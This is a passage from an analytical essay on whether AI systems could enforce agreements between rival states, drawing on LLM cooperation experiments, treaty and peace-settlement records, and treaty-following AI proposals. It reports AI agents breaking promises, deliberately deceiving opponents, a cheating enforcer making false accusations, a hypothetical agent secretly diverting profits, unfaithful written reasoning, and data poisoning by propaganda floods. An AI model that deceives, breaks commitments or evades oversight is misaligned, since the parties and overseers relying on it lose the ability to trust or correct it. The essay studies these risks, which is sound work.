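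These experiments differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but waiting might pay off only in the first, where a player could not tell a truly obstinate opponent from a bluffing one. An AI enforcer that let each side see exactly what the other had committed to might shorten standoffs of that kind. It would not help if both sides had already committed to incompatible demands, as in the demand game.

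### Language models offered contracts and mediators

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of commitment devices for language models. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and older GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash (with and without step-by-step reasoning) and Qwen3-30B, a small open model. The models were told to maximise their own points and made more than 50,000 decisions playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and three similar games against one another.

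With no commitment device, the newer models almost always defected, while GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Tewolde and colleagues then added one device at a time. Under a contract, players agree on payments that depend on what each does. For example, a player who defects might have to compensate one who cooperated. This deters cheating in the same way as the penalty in the disarmament example. A mediator makes the move for any player who delegates to it, and can be set to cooperate only if the others delegate too. The models wrote the contracts and the mediators' rules, then voted on which to use.

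The table gives the share of the possible gains from cooperation that the models obtained on average. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which models that earn more become more common over time.

| Device | Share of the gains | After the more successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners' records | 23% | not calculated |
| Reputation, with partners' records only | 32% | not calculated |
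| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, nearly all of these devices allow full cooperation, so the differences come from how well the models used them. Contracts seem to have worked best because one good proposal was enough. Once the models chose it, nearly all of them signed, and the right move was then easy to see. With reputation, each model had to interpret a changing set of partners, and more information about them made cooperation slightly worse.

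Even when a contract secured cooperation, the players did not always share the gains equally. On a scale where 100 is what each player gets if everybody cooperates, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114 under contracts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56. These averages are rough, but they fit Kalai and colleagues' theorem that conditional commitments can support very unequal deals as well as fair ones.

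#### Broken promises and badly understood contracts

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) gave models a longer task. Two players cross a small board, giving up a coloured chip for each square, and on most boards at least one of them needs chips that only the other has. They can promise to use their own chips for each other's later moves, but nothing enforces these promises. The team tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models from Meta and two Qwen3 models, each playing a copy of itself.

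The models broke 32 per cent of these promises on average. Haiku 4.5 broke only 1 per cent, while the smaller Qwen3 model broke 94 per cent. Some players broke promises because they had run out of chips. When the players could negotiate a contract that software carried out automatically, their joint score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum.

Contracts in ordinary language did worse. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 61 per cent of games without a contract, 79 per cent with a contract in code, and 46 per cent with one in ordinary language. The AI judge that interpreted the contracts was highly accurate, so enforcement was not the main problem. Both kinds of contract covered too few squares for the players to reach the goal, but players with an ordinary-language contract acted as if it covered everything they needed and proposed about half as many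 further trades. An enforcer with good judgement would therefore not be enough if the parties misunderstood what they had signed.

The gains also went mostly to the weaker side. On boards where one player could finish alone and the other could not, contracts in code raised the weaker player's score by 68 per cent and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. The stronger models still signed, but a state in that position would probably ask for more. The models sometimes did too when the contract divided points instead of paying for squares. In 39 per cent of those unequal games, only one player was promised anything, and strong players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers finished 7.4 points ahead on average.

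#### When contracts drive business away

Contracts reduced trade in a simulated marketplace. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), agents completed 12,563 trades over 200 rounds with no special rules, but only 2,717 when they had to use contracts with penalties for breach. They treated the penalty as a risk to themselves and often refused to sign. They also breached 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due, and agents that had paid a penalty became even less willing to sign another.

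A mediator that guaranteed both halves of a trade worked much better. Agents sent most trades through it, and none of the remaining trades ended in a breach, perhaps because agents who feared being cheated could use the mediator instead. Costly sanctions worked least well, because each agent preferred to let others pay for punishing cheats.

The difference from Tewolde and colleagues' results probably comes from how the agents would have behaved without a contract. Even a clumsy contract can help when nearly everyone would defect, but when most agents already trade honestly, it mainly adds extra steps and new chances to refuse. The two armed states look more like the first case. But *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), which compared commitment mechanisms in simulated bank runs, debt rollovers and crowdfunding, also found that their effectiveness depended on the setting,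 so a mechanism that works in one game may fail in another.

Models also differ a great deal in how much they cooperate before anyone adds a device. In a public goods game in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), with no manager and no communication, Claude cooperated 100 per cent of the time, Gemini 96 per cent, DeepSeek 64 per cent, Grok 16 per cent and Qwen never. Qwen also broke 13 per cent of its explicit promises, about ten times the rate of any other model. But Claude and Gemini models nearly always defected in Tewolde and colleagues' games, so cooperation seems to depend heavily on the game and the instructions. It is therefore risky to use one test to predict how a model would behave as an enforcer.

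*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let language models choose between groups with and without sanctions, much as in Gürerk and colleagues' experiment. It found that models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, often cooperated less than some simpler models. Tewolde and colleagues saw newer models defect with or without reasoning, so long reasoning is probably not the whole explanation.

### Models that publish their strategies

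Program equilibrium needs players who can read each other's programs correctly. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tested whether language models can do this, using 239 programs written by people for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict from the code whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the programs' names gave no clues, and 84 per cent when every name in the code was scrambled. Models made more mistakes with programs that acted partly at random.

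That is impressive for a language model reading unfamiliar code, but it still means misjudging about one program in eight. The programs were also short, and nobody had tried to hide anything in most of them.

In another experiment in the same paper, Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, wrote programs that played against each other. After each game, each side could read the other's last program and rewrite its own. The experimenters told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents tried more tricks but did not score much better than their opponents.

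However, after the first game the programs mostly stopped reading each other's code and instead responded to their opponents' past moves, using strategies similar to tit for tat. Such cooperation depends on repeated dealings, which rivals could not count on if one breach might end the contest. In a simulation of which types would spread, both the honest and the deceptive agents could become established in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but agents that only maximised their score took over in a more complicated game about collecting coins.

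### When the enforcer cheats

Nearly all these experiments use an honest enforcer. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) is an exception, set in a simulated town where AI agents can steal, fight and burn down buildings. All the agents used a Grok model because Grok agents had been the most violent in the earlier simulation that the town was based on.

The researchers first compared punishing crimes with preventing them. When software blocked forbidden actions before they took effect, no crimes occurred, and it blocked 341 attempts in 18 runs. Punishment worked badly on the worst offender. In one study, a single agent, whose instructions had pushed it towards crime, committed at least 86 per cent of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Punished agents typically offended again within an hour of simulated time. This suggests that removing an option works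 better than penalising it, at least for agents that do not respond to penalties the way people often do.

The researchers then divided the agents among three organisations and let one of them run the system that enforced the rules. While that organisation was honest, there were no crimes. When it cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, rejected all 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against innocent agents. The victims kept filing useless complaints and did not try to expel the cheating organisation's agents, although the rules allowed it.

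In an alternative system with no central enforcer, every organisation held a copy of a shared record and independently checked each action against the agreed rules. The same attempts at cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. Two hostile states might prefer this design, since neither would have to trust the other's enforcer.

But it worked partly because the town's rules were simple enough for software to check exactly, such as whether an agent was allowed to use a particular tool. It is much harder to judge whether a new kind of data centre violates the purpose of a treaty, and honest checkers might disagree. Software in a simulated town can also block every theft, whereas two governments would need to control real weapons. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who designed the record system, note that the agents had no way to attack it.

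### Small stakes, short games and borrowed enforcers

The students earned between $17 and $34 on average, depending on the experiment and version. McBride and Skaperdas also gave each student a starting balance so that nobody could go bankrupt, which is sensible in a laboratory but removes the fear of ruin on which Moorhouse's insurance argument depends. Leaders who risked losing their country might fight less than the students did, because war is a gamble, or might fight sooner, because they could not bear to fall behind. Tingley's judgement, which is not an experimental result, is that there is no reason why the length of the future should affect leaders and students in opposite ways.

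Experiments with language models do not solve this problem, since points in a prompt are an even weaker incentive than a few dollars. The models are also poor substitutes for people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with earlier human experiments. People cooperate in 20 to 50 per cent of Prisoner's Dilemma decisions, but every model cooperated either far more often or not at all. The experiments are more useful as evidence about AI systems that might negotiate or enforce agreements, though such evidence goes out of date quickly. The newest models in the tests by Tewolde, Wyse and their colleagues and in the programming games were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all released in 2025. AI companies have since released much more capable models, which might be better both at writing contracts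 and at finding ways around them.

In most of these studies, the experimenter also supplied the enforcer. When two models signed a contract in code, the software moved the chips, and a player that did not have the chips it owed scored zero. The players did not have to build the enforcer, check that it was impartial or stop each other from seizing it. The high signing rates therefore show how much demand there might be for an enforcer that everyone trusted, but not how much there would be for one that states could actually build.

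None of the experiments let players choose between a temporary deal and a permanent one, but Tingley's game suggests that the choice could matter. In the long version, B can expect about $2.13 from fighting at once. If A could give B the whole resource in the first period and make a binding promise to do the same in the next two, B could expect about $2.46 from peace, and A would still do slightly better than by fighting. A promise covering two more periods would therefore have been enough to prevent the conflict, even though the game could in principle go on for ever. Researchers could test which kinds of deal players prefer by selling them binding promises of different lengths, some that both players could cancel together and some that nobody could cancel.

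## The record of treaties, peace settlements, constitutions and pricing software

Governments have to decide how long each treaty will last, a choice these experiments left out. Factions ending a civil war, people drafting a constitution and firms setting prices face similar choices. None of them has had an AI enforcer, but their record shows how tightly they bound themselves by other means.

### Treaties with end dates

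In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, made between 1925 and 2004. The typical agreement lasts for a limited time. More than 80 per cent of the economic agreements have an end date, as do just over half of the environmental ones.

Under international law, a treaty with no clause about ending or leaving normally continues indefinitely, and the law presumes that its members may not withdraw. Governments could therefore have made their agreements permanent by leaving such clauses out, but most agreements in the sample include one. According to the book's chapter on *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, 70 per cent of the agreements let a member leave, and 19 per cent contain an escape clause, which lets a member set aside some obligations without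 leaving. Only 13 of the 234 agreements have no withdrawal clause, no escape clause and no end date.

An end date can insure the parties to an agreement against unpredictable events, as Koremenos argued in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005). It can also make a promise easier to believe. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, gives the example of the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which set export quotas to keep prices up. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers wanted room for the growth they expected. A short term let both groups sign, because each did better by keeping to the quotas until they expired than by breaking them. The members renegotiated the quotas several times, and by 1983 Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. The United States joined to prop up Latin American economies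 during the Cold War, and would probably have refused an indefinite commitment.

Brazil was in the position of Fearon's declining state, yet it accepted a deal that its rivals could soon reopen. It could take that risk because a smaller coffee quota would not leave it defenceless and its share was shrinking slowly.

Some temporary treaties become permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, partly because countries without nuclear weapons did not want to renounce them for ever before seeing how the treaty worked. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. This is the best real example of a limited deal becoming open-ended, though members kept the right to leave on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

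### How often states leave

Three studies of states leaving treaties or international organisations define departure differently. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted every notice of withdrawal from a multilateral treaty registered with the United Nations. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, counted only cases in which one state left and the others stayed bound. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counted voluntary departures from organisations that have a secretariat and at least three member states.

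| Count | Years | Departures | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helfer | 1945–2004 | 1,547 | 32,021 ratifications |
| Schmidt | 1945–2010 | 572 | 74,255 ratifications |
| von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | 1914–2022 | 387 | 534 organisations |

Helfer's data contain about one departure for every 21 ratifications, and Schmidt's about one for every 130. The rates differ partly because Helfer's total includes routine departures, such as leaving an old labour convention after ratifying its replacement. Of 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 had seen a member leave by the end of 2004. The share was higher for older treaties, at 14 per cent of those concluded between 1945 and 1949.

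States usually insist on a right to leave a treaty but seldom use it. Helfer explains that an exit clause persuades more states to join, and perhaps to promise more, because they know they can leave if the treaty turns out badly. But members also have less reason to invest in a treaty that others may abandon. Arms-control treaties often require a departing state to show that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but they leave that judgement to the state itself. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

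A state that leaves a treaty does lose some cooperation from the remaining members. Schmidt compared how often other states ratified agreements with the departing state before and after it left. Members of the abandoned treaty ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with it over the next seven years, while states outside the treaty did not react in the same way. A loss of that size might discourage a government from leaving a fisheries agreement, but it would hardly matter to one that expected to dominate the world by leaving an AI treaty.

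In the newest count, Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found three or four withdrawals a year over the whole period, even though the number of organisations has grown. This does not support the common impression that withdrawals are increasing. Their data end in 2022, before President Trump's January 2026 order to leave more than 60 organisations and treaties. The list includes the UN climate convention, as McBrien (2026) reported in *Trump Orders U.S. Withdrawal from International Organizations and Treaties*. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call the list's length unprecedented, but point out that it names only a handful of the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations to which the United States belongs.

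They also found that about half the states that leave an organisation later return. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural body, in the 1980s and again in 2018, rejoined both times, and is due to leave a third time on 31 December 2026. Governments often use withdrawal to bargain for changes, and they carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to withdraw.

States whose power is declining are more likely to leave an organisation, because they expect to have even less influence later, while rising states have a reason to wait. In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks early for much the same reason. Leaving an organisation is far milder than attacking, and the state may be able to rejoin.

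### Promises that ask for little

States may stay in their treaties mainly because the treaties require little of them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, compare states to school orchestras that rehearse less but make no more mistakes, perhaps because they have switched to easier music. Governments that cannot enforce demanding treaties may likewise sign undemanding ones, in which case their compliance is weak evidence about whether enforcement matters.

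Downs and colleagues measure the depth of a treaty by how far it changes what states would otherwise have done. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to cut them, and each threatens to raise them again if the other cheats. The deeper the cut, the more a country gains by cheating. A 5 per cent cut needs a threat of only two periods of retaliation, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

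Their historical evidence fits this. SALT II, the American–Soviet arms treaty of 1979, would have let each side's stock of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent, roughly what both had planned anyway. Most of the early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol, which they later tightened into a near-complete ban with restrictions on trade with non-members. The Washington naval treaty, which the great powers signed after the First World War, was much more ambitious, and they broke it repeatedly. Japan and Italy each built a cruiser about 20 per cent larger than announced.

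When countries did cooperate more deeply, they also strengthened enforcement. Under the old world trade rules, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling. When governments founded the World Trade Organization in 1995 and agreed to open their markets further, they made approval of retaliation automatic unless every member objected. The member states of the European Union gave their common court more power as they integrated.

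Downs and colleagues concede that some deep treaties, such as the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, had no special means of enforcement. They doubt these treaties were as deep as they look, because the Soviet system that had built the missiles was collapsing. This is plausible but hard to test, since nobody knows what the Soviet Union would have built without the treaty. Their argument gained support in 2019, when the missile treaty ended after each side had accused the other of cheating and the United States had withdrawn.

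A strong enforcer can also fail without any member leaving. Since December 2019, the World Trade Organization's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases because the United States, which remained a member throughout, blocked new appointments. A country that loses a dispute can now appeal to a body that cannot hear the case, which in effect restores the old veto.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that states are no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement than other organisations. The states that mind tough enforcement most may never have joined, so the finding does not show that states do not mind it.

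AI diplomacy has so far produced little that would need enforcing. Six countries and ten companies have signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign. Anthropic did, but it had already made its own promise to give outside evaluators access, so the testing commitment probably changed little for it. Some researchers have drafted far more demanding AI treaties, but no government has adopted them.

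### Outside guarantees after civil wars

Civil wars are a harder test, because the side that loses out when a settlement breaks down may not survive. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, Walter (1997) asks why, between 1940 and 1990, the two sides negotiated an end to 55 per cent of wars between states but only 20 per cent of civil wars.

Walter attributes this to a commitment problem. Two states that make peace can keep their armies, so either can fight again if the other cheats. Two factions that agree to share one country have to merge or disband their forces. Even if they do this gradually, at some point each becomes unable to defend itself, and each knows that the other may be waiting for that moment. Even a plan that was 95 per cent safe might not be safe enough, so factions that agree on everything else might still go on fighting.

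An outside power can protect both sides until they have a joint army and government. Walter argues that such a guarantor is credible only if it has its own interest in keeping the promise, enough force to punish whichever side cheats, and a visible sign of resolve, such as troops already on the ground. Examples include Britain in Zimbabwe and Syria in Lebanon.

Of the 41 civil wars Walter examined, 17 involved serious talks, and 8 of those ended in a settlement that lasted at least five years. Talks always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, whatever the two sides' aims or ethnic differences, and usually failed otherwise. Walter's later book, *Committing to Peace*, adds that factions need guaranteed shares of power in the first postwar government as well as protection during disarmament.

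The result is striking, but it rests on very few cases and some debatable coding. Walter counts an outside force of at least 10,000 soldiers as a strong guarantee if it brought peace, and admits that this blurs the line between a settlement the factions chose and one that outsiders imposed. This coding also makes success part of the definition of a strong guarantee. The five-year standard is also generous. Walter counts Lebanon's war of 1975–76 as settled, though fighting continued on and off until 1990. Sudan's settlement of 1972 held for eleven years before war returned.

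Guarantors also choose which talks to guarantee. Suppose factions hold 10 easy sets of talks, which succeed 90 per cent of the time, and 10 hard ones, which succeed 10 per cent of the time. Outside powers guarantee 8 of the easy ones, but the guarantees have no effect. Talks with a guarantee would succeed 90 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for the rest. To correct for this, researchers need to know why guarantors step in. Dwyer (2017), in *Window for Peace*, noted that nobody had yet systematically studied how such guarantees come about.

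Selection bias can also make peacekeepers look less useful than they are. In later work on civil wars, Page Fortna found that they tend to go where peace is hardest to keep. In 2021, Walter, Lise Howard and Fortna reviewed the statistical research on peacekeeping and found a consistent link with less violence and longer peace. Studies with different data and methods agree on this, so selection is unlikely to explain all of it.

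Fortna's *Peace Time* (2004) examined a similar question in 48 ceasefires in wars between states. Fortna accounted for conditions that make peace easier or harder, such as how decisively the war had ended and how often the two sides had fought before. Peace lasted longer when the agreement created a demilitarised zone, brought in peacekeepers or an outside guarantor, or set up a joint commission to settle disputes. Most of these measures work by making a surprise attack harder and keeping accidents from escalating, not by forcing either side to keep the peace. Two armed states may therefore get much of what they need without a powerful enforcer.

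One of Fortna's cases shows how such an arrangement can end. Israel and Syria separated their forces in 1974 with a buffer zone patrolled by UN observers, and the line stayed mostly quiet for 50 years. When the Syrian government fell in December 2024, Israel declared that the agreement had collapsed and moved troops into the zone.

Some settlements have worked by giving guarantees that expire. In 1958, Colombia's two main parties ended a decade of civil war by agreeing to alternate the presidency and divide government posts equally for 16 years. No foreign army enforced the pact, and it held for the full term. The 1979 settlement that ended white rule in Rhodesia reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the new parliament's lower house for white voters and protected those seats for seven years. Parliament abolished them in 1987. For the first dangerous years, each deal guaranteed a share of power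 to the side that feared being shut out, and it left later terms to politics.

### Constitutions and clauses nobody may amend

A constitution has to bind people who never signed it. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton examined more than 900 national constitutions written since 1789 and found that half were gone within about 19 years. If constitutions kept failing at that rate, only about one in 38 would last a century. Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that every constitution should expire after 19 years, so that no generation could govern the next.

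Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions tended to last longer when they were easier to amend, when more groups took part in writing them, and when they were more detailed. People who can amend a constitution have less reason to replace it. These are only correlations, and countries that trust their politicians with easy amendment may be more stable to begin with. The US Constitution is an exception because it has lasted despite being very hard to amend, though courts have often changed how it applies without altering the text.

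Even so, drafters have increasingly tried to put some clauses beyond amendment. Yaniv Roznai counted them in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017).

| When the constitution was adopted | Constitutions | With an unamendable clause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1789–1944 | 306 | 52 | 17% |
| 1945–1988 | 286 | 78 | 27% |
| 1989–2013 | 150 | 81 | 54% |

Unamendable constitutional clauses protect things like human dignity in Germany, the republic in France or the official religion in some Muslim countries. They bind parliaments and voters, but people can still replace the whole constitution. France made its republican government unamendable in 1884. In 1940, after defeat by Germany, its parliament handed power to Marshal Pétain, who ended the republic anyway. Like the code of The DAO, the clause held only while enough people were willing to keep running the system that contained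 it.

Courts can also undo a clause they are supposed to uphold. The constitution of Honduras limited presidents to one term and prohibited any amendment of that limit. In 2015 the country's Supreme Court ruled the limit invalid, and the sitting president ran again in 2017 and won. An AI enforcer might be harder to pack with allies than a court, but anyone who could change how it interpreted its terms would not need to amend them.

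In 1861, American politicians tried to use permanence to reassure a rival. After several slave states seceded, Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred any later constitutional amendment giving Congress power over slavery in the states. Abraham Lincoln said he had no objection to making that protection "express and irrevocable". The seceding states did not come back, only a few states ratified the amendment, and war began within weeks. Four years later the country abolished slavery by constitutional amendment. If both sides had accepted the offer and had an enforcer to uphold it, they might have avoided a war by making one of the worst features of their society permanent, and the enslaved people would have had no say in it.

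A constitution can last without an unamendable clause if the people it restrains do better by keeping it. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a professor of political economy, recounts Douglass North and Barry Weingast's argument about England. Before 1688, the Crown often changed the terms of its loans, so wary lenders charged it high rates. After 1688, it needed Parliament's consent to change them. The Crown kept to the new arrangement because Parliament funded the state and had shown that it could remove a king.

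The essay contrasts this with Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude. It tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power, but Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it at any time. The essay likens this to the rule of Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose enlightened policies did not bind his successors. It suggests that Anthropic could accept outside reviewers with the power to halt its work, on condition that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did the same. A rival government would likewise object to an AI enforcer that its developer could retrain alone.

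### Pricing software

Firms already use software to make simple commitments to each other, though they may not think of it that way. An online shop that lets a program set its prices decides in advance how it will respond to its rivals. If the program checks rivals' prices every hour while a rival changes its own only once a week, the rival knows that the program will respond to any price cut almost at once.

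Pricing software can raise prices even when sellers have made no agreement. Suppose two shops sell similar goods that cost them nothing, and each sells 12 units, minus 3 for every dollar of its own price, plus 2 for every dollar of its rival's. If they set prices at the same time, both charge $3 and earn $27. Now suppose one shop changes its price slowly and the other has software that always picks its most profitable reply. The slow shop knows the software will respond to a higher price by raising its own, so it charges $3.43. The software then charges $3.14. The slow shop earns $27.43 and the fast one $29.63, so both earn more than before, and their customers pay higher prices.

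In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay studied hourly prices for allergy medicines at five large American online retailers. Some retailers could change prices several times a day, while others did so daily or weekly. The fastest reacted quickly when slower rivals changed their prices. For the same products, the retailer that updated daily charged about 10 per cent more than the fastest, and those that updated weekly charged about 30 per cent more. Using a model, Brown and MacKay estimated that these differences in speed raised average prices by about 5 per cent compared with ordinary competition. That estimate depends on the model, because nobody could observe the same market without the software, and retailers also differ in other ways, such as which customers they attract.

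Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) provide newer evidence from German petrol stations. They inferred which stations had adopted pricing software from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. In places with two or three competing stations, profit margins rose only when all of them had adopted it. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay show that a firm with faster software and some power to commit could in theory push a rival into charging more, and earn more profit than it would from equal collusion. This resembles the game of demands, except that only one side can commit, so the two sides cannot commit to incompatible demands.

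A shop can revoke these commitments at any time by rewriting its software. They work because the shop changes the rule much less often than the program changes the price. Rivals can also learn the rule by watching prices, without inspecting the code, whereas nobody could test Perimeter to learn how it would respond. Temporary commitments can evidently be strong enough to change how rivals behave. But price wars cost little and happen often enough for both sides to learn from them, and a great power could not safely learn another's rules for retaliation that way.

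### Choosing flexibility or lacking an enforcer

Parties may leave themselves a way out of agreements because they want one, or because they have never had an enforcer they could trust with anything stricter. If they want flexibility, an AI enforcer would mostly uphold temporary or amendable deals. If they have only lacked a trustworthy enforcer, building one could lead them to seek permanent agreements, even though treaties have never shown a demand for permanence.

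Ordinary treaties mostly support the first explanation. Koremenos found that agreements were more likely to have an end date when the future was hard to predict, as one would expect if governments wanted to adjust the terms. Almost half of the economic agreements in the sample have formal provisions for punishment, yet more than 80 per cent also have an end date. The members of the European Union added an explicit right to leave in 2009, although they already had a powerful court to enforce their agreements. Britain used that right to leave in 2020.

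The second explanation fits better where a broken promise could be fatal. The factions Walter studied often agreed on terms and then went back to war because nobody could protect them. Those that found a guarantor accepted disarmament, a much deeper commitment than most states ever make. Downs and colleagues would add that shallow treaties are weak evidence of what states would sign if they could enforce more. But even these factions wanted protection mainly until they had a working government and a joint army, so most needed a strong enforcer for a few years rather than permanently.

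People sometimes choose permanence when a reliable enforcer is available. American states traditionally limited how long a private trust could last, and many began to drop the limit in the 1980s and 1990s. Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach estimated in 2005 that about $100 billion had moved into states that did so. Much of this money probably moved to avoid tax, since states that taxed the trusts' income saw no clear increase in trust assets. But the trusts, like most unamendable clauses, let people control their successors and were not meant to reassure a rival. The Corwin Amendment was meant to reassure a rival, and it failed.

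The record is therefore a poor guide to what the United States and China would do with an enforcer that both trusted. Neither has ever been offered a guarantor that met Walter's second condition, because no outside power has been strong enough to punish them. Their past treaties suggest that they would want most agreements to have an end date or a way out. But they might want a much firmer guarantee for a deal about decisive AI capabilities, at least until neither could use those capabilities to destroy the other.

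## Whether an AI enforcer could be inspected and trusted

The factions in the civil wars Walter studied could judge a foreign guarantor by its troops and by what it stood to lose if the war resumed. Two states deciding whether to rely on an AI enforcer would have to examine its software, the machines it ran on and anything the other side might have built in secret. They would need to establish five things.

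1. The enforcer's goals match the treaty, even in situations that nobody has tested.
2. The system at work in both countries is the one that the inspectors examined.
3. Nobody has tampered with it, whether by changing its weights or by feeding it false information.
4. No army, police force or AI system strong enough to defy it lies outside its reach.
5. Its goals will persist as it learns, and every later version will have the same ones.

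A failure on any of these five could make the others worthless. If a state were 90 per cent sure of each, and its doubts were independent, it would be only 59 per cent sure of all five.

The easiest part of inspecting an AI enforcer is confirming that both countries run the same weights. But an AI agent also includes its instructions, its tools and the software around it, and a state could publish one set of instructions and use another. Finding a hidden force mostly means finding hardware, and arms inspectors have long experience of similar work. It is much harder to determine the enforcer's goals and whether they will last.

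### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Giving the AI a narrower job would simplify the question of goals. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that obey their own state except where an order would breach a named treaty, and that do not police other states. They resemble the foreclosure guarantee that Patell and Guest imagined, but they follow the text of a treaty instead of a single ban on attacking other countries. If such agents ran most of a state's army and government, the state would find it hard to cheat.

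The proposal arose from concern about agents that are loyal to their owners and indifferent to the law. *Law-Following AI 3* describes two hypothetical AI firms, X and Y, that consider splitting their future profits so that neither has to race. Y's agent, built to maximise the value of Y's shares, could create a second agent that secretly earns money and posts cheques straight to Y's shareholders. X refuses the deal because it foresees that this money would never pass through Y, leaving X unable to claim its half.

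As a remedy, the two firms could promise that all their advanced agents will obey the law, and let a neutral inspector, sworn to secrecy, check the agents and how the firms trained them. They would settle any ambiguity in favour of tighter limits on the agents. In a dispute, neither firm could use AI lawyers unless the other had equal access to them.

*Treaty-Following AI* argues that states face the same difficulty. An official who receives an illegal order may refuse it, leak it or worry about prosecution, while an AI agent may do none of these things. In experiments that the paper cites, machines complied with requests to cheat more often than people did. An agent might also break a treaty without orders because it judged that its government would benefit. A rival could not tell whether the government had ordered the violation, so even an honest government would struggle to prove its good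 faith.

#### From the text to a decision

In the paper's simplest design, the agent writes out its reasoning before it accepts a goal or takes an action. It looks for treaty provisions that the plan might breach and considers the plausible readings of each. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law or the rulings of a tribunal. It then estimates the probability of a breach and refuses if that probability exceeds a limit the parties have set. For routine decisions it could rely on rules of thumb or stored answers, because a full legal analysis of every action would use too much computing power.

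AI systems can already do some of this work. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the Jessup competition, a leading contest for students of international law. The judges gave them average to superior scores but found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation and clarity.

States could write much longer treaties for AI agents to read. The text might contain separate obligations for individual military bases or undersea cables, and rules that take effect only if somebody develops a certain technology. It would also have to cover the agents themselves, because treaties bind states and an agent might otherwise conclude that it is not bound. The parties could prevent this by naming the agents in the text and accepting responsibility for whatever they do. The paper argues that this is better than making the agents legal persons, which would blur the state's own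 responsibility, and that the existing law of state responsibility already comes close to allowing it.

The agents would also need rules for interpreting the treaty. The default rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. An interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. It also considers how the parties have applied the treaty since signing it. If the meaning is still obscure, it can turn to the records of the negotiations.

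A state could exploit these rules by flooding the internet with false evidence of how the parties had applied the treaty. A Russian propaganda network has produced as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. To guard against this, the parties could limit the agents to authenticated records. They could also write their own rules of interpretation and appoint a human tribunal, which could rule on hypothetical cases before real ones arose. The tribunal would give people the final word and let the treaty's meaning develop, though its rulings might drift from what the states intended.

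When the agreement's text has two defensible readings, each state will want its own agents to choose the one that favours it. The agents of two rivals might then follow the same text in different ways, leaving each side convinced that the other is cheating. The paper relies largely on the parties to tolerate such differences.

#### Gaps in the proposal

An agent's written reasoning may not be the reasoning that produced its decision. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked language models how to establish a rule of customary international law, which comes from the practice of states. The models described the correct method and gave plausible answers, but had not used that method to reach them. This may be more likely with legal questions than with mathematical ones, because a false step in a legal argument can make the desired conclusion easier to reach, while one in a calculation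 usually makes the result wrong.

The parties might decide they do not need to see the agents' reasoning. They could test the agents until both sides accepted the answers, much as people assess a human judge by the consistency of the rulings. But a team of agents can break a treaty even if each member passes such tests, because each may find its own part of the team's plan legal.

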